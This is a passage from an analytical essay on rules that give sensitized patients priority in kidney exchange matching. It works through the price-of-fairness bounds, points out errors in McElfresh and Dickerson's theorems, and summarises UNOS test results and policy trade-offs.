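For the same reason, a fixed Δ gives hard-to-match patients less priority in a larger pool. If every number in the worked example doubles and Δ stays at 2.5, the rule selects A instead of B, even though the proportions haven't changed. A programme can avoid this by setting Δ as a share of the efficient total, as McElfresh and Dickerson do in their tests.

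Some recent work on medical triage supports a shift in the opposite direction. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) start from crisis guidelines that put the worst-off patients first in normal times and save as many people as possible in an emergency. In their simplest example, overall welfare v is the solution of

v = (1 − v) × average survival chance + v × lowest survival chance.

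The worst-off patient counts for more as overall welfare rises. They also describe a family of functions that does the opposite, shifting towards maximising the total as welfare rises. With a fixed Δ, the hybrid rule behaves more like this second family when all utilities grow in proportion, but McElfresh and Dickerson give no sign in their argument that they intended this.

### Three or more groups

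McElfresh and Dickerson extend the rule to any number of groups in a fixed order of priority, such as bands of CPRA score. With n groups, a matching scores n·u₁ if the highest and lowest group utilities differ by at most Δ, where u₁ is the utility of the top-priority group. Otherwise it scores its total utility, plus Δ for each group with utility below u₁ and minus Δ for each group above it. The rule breaks ties in the fair region by the second group's utility, then the third's, and so on.

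Theorem 9 gives the limit for this version:

PoF ≤ 2(n − 1 − Z)Δ / u_E,

where Z is the number of groups that get less than the top-priority group in the efficient matching. With two groups, Z is either 0, which gives 2Δ/u_E as before, or 1, which gives zero. So if sensitized patients already get more than the others in the efficient matching, the theorem implies that the rule loses nothing.

A small example contradicts this. Let Δ be 4 and the options be (5, 4) and (6, 2). The efficient matching is (5, 4), with a total of 9, so Z is 1 and the formula gives a limit of zero. Both options lie in the fair region, where (5, 4) scores 10 and (6, 2) scores 12. The rule therefore selects (6, 2), losing one of the nine transplants.

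The proof assumes that the efficient matching lies in the utilitarian region, but the theorem omits this condition. In that region, an efficient matching that favours sensitized patients would already have the full bonus, so no matching with a lower total could beat it. In the example, (5, 4) has a bonus of only 1, which is less than the full bonus. Without the Z term, the limit becomes 2(n − 1)Δ/u_E, which holds in every case because the bonus or penalty never exceeds (n − 1)Δ. This limit loosens with each added group and is 4Δ/u_E for three groups. The two-group limit is still 2Δ/u_E.

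A more serious problem is that, with three groups, a small change in utility can make the score jump. McElfresh and Dickerson state that the added and subtracted Δs keep the score continuous, but this is true for two groups and not for three. With Δ at 2, the outcome (5, 4, 3) is just inside the fair region and scores 3 × 5 = 15. If the third group's utility falls to 2.99, the outcome leaves the fair region and scores 5 + (4 + 2) + (2.99 + 2) = 15.99. The change in the third group raises the second group's bonus from 1, its gap from the first group, to the full 2.

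This can happen with whole transplants too. If Δ is 3, (5, 4, 2) scores 15 and (5, 4, 1) scores 16. A programme could turn the first matching into the second by ending a chain one transplant early, and the rule would choose the second, although one patient loses a kidney and nobody gains. McElfresh and Dickerson also state that at least one top-scoring matching will be Pareto optimal, meaning that no group could do better without another doing worse. That is false if these two matchings are the only options. Capping the bonus or penalty for each group separately would fix the problem, because the scores would then be 15 and 14. Their tests use only two groups, so the error does not affect the results.

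### Chen and Hooker's alternative

In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2020) repeat the claim that the hybrid rule's score is continuous, but they raise two objections to the rule. First, somebody must fix the order of priority in advance. They accept that this is possible in kidney exchange but point out that it is not possible in many other settings. Second, the rule uses the lexicographic comparison only among outcomes tied for the highest score.

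The second objection matters even with two groups. If B in the worked example were (4, 2), it would still score 8 at Δ = 2.5 and beat A, but the programme would give up four transplants instead of one to help the same two sensitized patients. The score does not include the three additional transplants that the other group would lose.

Their own method, which Chen and Hooker (2021) develop further in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, needs no fixed order. It gives priority to anyone whose utility is within Δ of the lowest, and works upwards from the worst-off:

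1. Maximise Hooker and Williams's function for n people, and fix the lowest utility at the value this produces.
2. Maximise a second function, which gives extra weight to the next-lowest utility, and fix that one too.
3. Continue in the same way, with less extra weight each time, until the next person is more than Δ above the lowest. The last function then settles everyone else's utility by maximising the total.

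If Δ is zero, the method maximises total utility. If Δ is very large, it raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Chen and Hooker prove that each function in the sequence is continuous. Their test problems, which included the health budget and a plan for disaster shelters, took at most 18 seconds to solve for each value of Δ.

The method would not favour sensitized patients as the hybrid rule does if a kidney exchange applied it to individual patients and gave every transplant a utility of 1. Raising the lowest utilities first would mean leaving as few patients as possible without a kidney, which gives the efficient matching. To favour sensitized patients, the exchange would have to give their transplants a different utility or compare groups by their average utility. The hybrid rule distinguishes sensitized patients without a kidney from other patients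 without one by using the fixed order of priority that Chen and Hooker object to.

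## What match data show, and which value judgements are left to people

The proofs do not show how often real match runs resemble the bad graphs. Dickerson and colleagues tested this on the first 73 match runs of the UNOS exchange, from October 2010 to August 2013. For each run, they compared the efficient matching with one that first matches as many highly sensitized patients as possible.

Strict priority reduced the number of matched patients by 4.09% on average, or 0.55 patients per run. About half the runs had no loss. The largest percentage loss was 33.33%, and no run lost more than four matched patients. The losses were smaller when measured in UNOS's priority points, at 2.76% on average and 19.04% at most, presumably because those points already favoured highly sensitized patients.

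When Dickerson and colleagues tested the weighted rule with values of γ from 0 to 10, an average of 9.3 to 9.9 patients were matched per run, including 2.9 to 3.8 highly sensitized patients. In runs this small, one lost transplant is about 10% of the total, so a high percentage can mean very few people.

All these figures assume that every planned transplant goes ahead. In another version of the test, a quarter of the planned transplants had a failure rate below 20% and the rest had a rate above 80%. Strict priority then lost nearly all the expected transplants in some runs, because the algorithm had to include even very unlikely transplants if they gave a sensitized patient any chance.

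### The 2018 test

McElfresh and Dickerson compared the three rules on 314 UNOS exchanges from 2010 to 2016. They capped cycles at three pairs and chains at 0, 3, 10 or 20. They gave every planned transplant the same probability of success, p, which they varied from 0.1 to 1, and the algorithm maximised the expected number of transplants. They recorded the price of fairness and %F, the utility that highly sensitized patients get as a percentage of the most they could get. In the earlier example, sensitized patients could get at most five transplants, so %F is 40% for matching A, 80% for B and 100% for C. A is the efficient matching, so it reaches 40% without a priority rule.

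Giving priority to sensitized patients reduces the expected number of transplants more when p, the probability that each planned transplant is possible, is low. A cycle of k pairs goes ahead only if all k transplants are possible, which has probability p^k, so its expected number of transplants is k·p^k. A sensitized patient might be able to take part only in a three-way cycle that needs a pair who could otherwise join a two-way swap.

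| p | Expected transplants, two-way swap | Expected transplants, three-way cycle | Loss from choosing the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | none |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.54 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 85% |

When p is below two thirds, the three-way cycle has the lower expected total. McElfresh and Dickerson describe the same discount for chains, although in the model that Dickerson and colleagues used, the transplants completed before a chain breaks still count.

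Some programmes do have a low p. If failures are independent, the 10% success rate of UNOS matches since 2016 corresponds to a p of about 0.32 for two-way swaps and 0.46 for three-way cycles. In the UK, Barkel and colleagues report that around 69% of selected transplants went ahead between 2019 and 2023, which means a p between 0.83 and 0.88 on the same assumptions.

With Δ at a tenth of the efficient total, the hybrid rule's loss stayed within its guaranteed limit of 20%, but at low p, highly sensitized patients got nothing in the worst case. At this setting, the rule accepts fewer expected transplants only if sensitized patients get at least 45% of the efficient total, and a three-way cycle that is unlikely to succeed rarely provides that much.

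Under the α-lexicographic rule, by contrast, %F never fell below the guaranteed 10% with α at 0.1, but the worst-case loss grew steadily as p fell. When p was 0.8 or less, raising α above 0.1 did not increase the worst-case loss. McElfresh and Dickerson point out that real exchange graphs are sparse and have very few feasible matchings, so a small α can have the same effect as an α of 1, as it does in their worst-case graphs. The weighted rule guaranteed neither a minimum %F nor a useful limit on the loss, and it too reached its worst-case loss at the smallest weight tested.

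McElfresh and Dickerson found much lower losses in pools they simulated from UNOS data, 32 with 64 vertices and 32 with 128. They suggest that the α-lexicographic rule may be suitable for pools like these. The difference is probably due to density rather than size, since the simulated pools had more edges per patient but the real ones were often larger. The comparison also makes the simulated pools look slightly better than they are, because the worst of 32 cases will usually be milder than the worst of 314.

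### Weaknesses of the test

McElfresh and Dickerson report only the worst cases for each rule, without averages to show how common they are. A rule's highest loss and lowest %F may come from different exchanges. The 314 exchanges are also not independent, because patients who go unmatched in one run usually reappear in the next.

The comparison with the weighted rule is unclear because a caption gives the rule's smallest γ as 0.1, while the description of the procedure and the appendix imply 2. If the rule had a high loss, the correct value must be 2, because the loss at a γ of 0.1 can't exceed γ/(γ + 1), or about 9%. But a γ of 2 counts a transplant to a sensitized patient three times as much as any other, which is a strong preference. A fairer comparison would have used a γ of 0.25, which has the same 20% limit on loss as the hybrid rule at the setting tested.

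The description of the α-lexicographic rule contains a similar slip. As printed, the rule requires sensitized patients to get at least a fraction α of what they get in the efficient matching. The efficient matching always meets that condition, so the rule would never reduce efficiency. The reported losses imply that the test used the correct definition, which requires at least a fraction α of the most that sensitized patients could get.

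For the hybrid rule, McElfresh and Dickerson chose the matching with the highest hybrid score from the α-lexicographic matchings for 11 values of α, from 0 to 1, instead of searching all possible matchings. The guarantee still holds, because an α of 0 gives the efficient matching and the chosen matching must score at least as high. If p is 1 and sensitized patients can get at most ten transplants, this shortcut always finds a top-scoring matching. In other cases it can miss one, so the full rule might have given a different loss and %F.

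### Uncertain weights

Using the same p for every transplant is a simplification, but programmes find it hard to estimate a separate p for each one. In *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange*, McElfresh, Bidkhori and Dickerson (2018) assumed a maximum number of failures and chose the matching with the best worst-case result. On UNOS data and simulated pools, this method's average result was typically about 1% better than the standard method's, and its results varied slightly less.

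They also considered uncertainty in the weights, which arises partly because policymakers disagree about, for example, whether to favour young patients or the sickest. In their tests, a method that guards against overestimated weights improved the worst result but lowered the median. If applied to disagreements about priority, the method would tend to avoid transplants whose value is disputed, which is itself a value judgement.

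The same paper proposes a budget for priority, which caps the total weight that a programme may add to favoured patients' transplants. If the programme only ever adds weight, the loss of transplants can't exceed the budget, so a budget of two would limit the loss to two transplants of ordinary weight. The budget limits a weighted rule's losses directly, whereas the hybrid rule depends on the gap between groups.

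### Priority over time

A patient who isn't matched in one run may be matched in the next. Kratz (2023), in *Conflicting Objectives in Kidney Exchange*, argues that a programme might therefore increase the number of transplants in the long run by taking rare opportunities to match sensitized patients, even if this means fewer transplants today. The tests on UNOS data treat each run separately, so they can't show whether this happens.

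Gao (2019), in *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange*, compared priority for highly sensitized patients with priority for those whose kidneys have almost stopped working, and counted the patients who would die waiting under each policy. Gao reports that the second policy has a 9.18% lower loss on US figures, but the paper's formula and inputs give about 64%. Gao calculates the difference between the two losses correctly but divides it by a number about seven times too large.

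Neither percentage is strong evidence. Gao left out chains and calculated both percentages from upper limits on the two losses, which don't show how far apart the actual losses are. Much of the gap comes from group size. Gao assumes that 30% of arriving patients are highly sensitized and 14% are critically ill, so giving priority to the critically ill displaces fewer people.

Barkel and colleagues review several studies that follow a pool over time. In one, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) estimated how useful each type of pair would be in later runs of the Canadian programme, and held back the most useful pairs unless using them now was worthwhile. In simulations, this led to more transplants, shorter average waits and a better result on a measure of fairness than maximising each run separately. Such results depend heavily on the assumptions. Two research groups reached opposite conclusions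 about whether letting a chain's last donor start another chain later would increase transplants, and suggested that differences in their set-ups probably explained this.

Chang and colleagues found that lotteries designed for fairness can shorten waiting times. Shuffling the pairs before each run worked almost as well. This may be because optimisation software does not choose evenly among equally good matchings. Demeulemeester and colleagues (2025), whose work Barkel and colleagues also review, found such a bias. Without a deliberate rule for breaking ties, a patient's chance of getting a kidney can depend on how the software works.

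### What policymakers have to decide

Before a programme can use any of these rules, someone has to choose the favoured group, the CPRA cutoff, the order of priority, the rule and the value of its parameter. McElfresh and Dickerson use highly sensitized patients as their example and leave policymakers to set α and Δ. They recommend the α-lexicographic rule if a guaranteed minimum for the favoured group matters more, and the hybrid rule if limiting the total loss matters more. They do not argue that any group deserves priority. In 2014, Dickerson and colleagues wrote that the most contentious fairness issue in kidney exchange was whether and how to prioritize sensitized patients.

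Which group should get priority depends on the reason for giving it. If the aim is to make up for poor chances of a match, highly sensitized patients are the obvious group. If the aim is to prevent deaths, a patient who is easy to match but deteriorating quickly may have a stronger claim than a sensitized patient who is stable on dialysis. The Spanish and Italian programmes also give priority to children, according to Kratz.

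The choice of CPRA cutoff affects the number of transplants. Kratz studied a rule that ranks patients above the cutoff individually, and proved that raising the cutoff never reduces the total. With a high enough cutoff, nobody gets priority and the rule maximises the number of transplants. A high cutoff also denies priority to patients who are only slightly easier to match than those who qualify.

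A programme can avoid the conflict between priority and total transplants by allowing only two-way swaps, as the French programme does. Kratz shows that a three-way cycle also avoids the conflict if each pair could also swap directly with either of the other two. But many three-way cycles don't meet this condition, and excluding them would reduce the number of transplants.

Even a lottery requires a choice between ideas of fairness. Chang and colleagues use the same graph as McElfresh and Dickerson's worst case for three-way cycles, in which one patient's only possible swap would prevent the three-way cycle. Maximising the expected number of transplants gives that patient no chance of a transplant. Maximising the lowest chance among all patients gives the patient a chance of 1/2 and reduces the expected total from 3 to 2.5. Maximising the product of everyone's chances gives the patient a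 chance of 1/3, with an expected total of about 2.67.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022), in *Adaptation, Comparison and Practical Implementation of Fairness Schemes in Kidney Exchange Programs*, defend lotteries by arguing that people will accept a bad outcome if the procedure gave them a fair chance. They rely partly on research about games. It is less clear that patients would feel the same way about missing out on a kidney that a different rule would have given them.

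### Points, tie-breaks and public opinion

Many European programmes give highly sensitized patients some priority, but Kratz notes that most use it only to choose between matchings with the same number of transplants. This loses no transplants within a run, but it can't help a sensitized patient whose transplant would reduce the total. A Dutch pilot used strict priority, as in the 2014 test. It first matched as many patients as possible who scored at least 85% on a measure similar to CPRA, and only then maximised the total.

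Kratz also mentions Spain as an exception, because its programme gives sensitized patients extra points. But Barkel and colleagues describe those points as the last of four criteria, so they can only break ties left by the first three, which are the number of transplants, the number of separate cycles and chains, and the number of possible replacements if a transplant falls through.

OPTN's points can do more than break ties. Other points aside, the flat sensitization bonus used until 2019 was equivalent to a γ of 1.25 in the weighted rule. The top of the revised scale is equivalent to a γ of 20, the highest value McElfresh and Dickerson tested. The loss in total transplants is at most 56% at the first value and 95% at the second, although actual losses are probably far smaller.

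In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2018), Rachel Freedman and colleagues, including Dickerson, took value judgements from the public instead. They asked people to choose between hypothetical patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, then used the answers to set weights for breaking ties between matchings of the same size. Their method therefore loses no transplants within a run, but it doesn't show how many transplants the public would give up for a sensitized patient. A popular preference also doesn't settle whether a factor such as a patient's drinking should count.

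### What a loss limit settles

An explicit limit would make part of the decision easier to check. A programme could announce that it will give up at most 10% of its transplants to prioritize sensitized patients, calculate the efficient matching after each run, and publish the actual loss alongside how many more of them were matched. Patients and doctors could then argue about whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

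The programme would still have to decide what period the limit covers. In a run with nine possible transplants, a 10% limit on each run rules out losing one, while a limit on the year's total would allow that loss. The programme would also have to decide whether to count planned or expected transplants, because the two counts can lead to different matchings when many planned transplants fall through.

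A limit on the loss also does not determine who bears it. Two matchings with the same total and the same number of sensitized patients can leave out different people, and one matching may leave out someone who is unlikely to survive until the next run.
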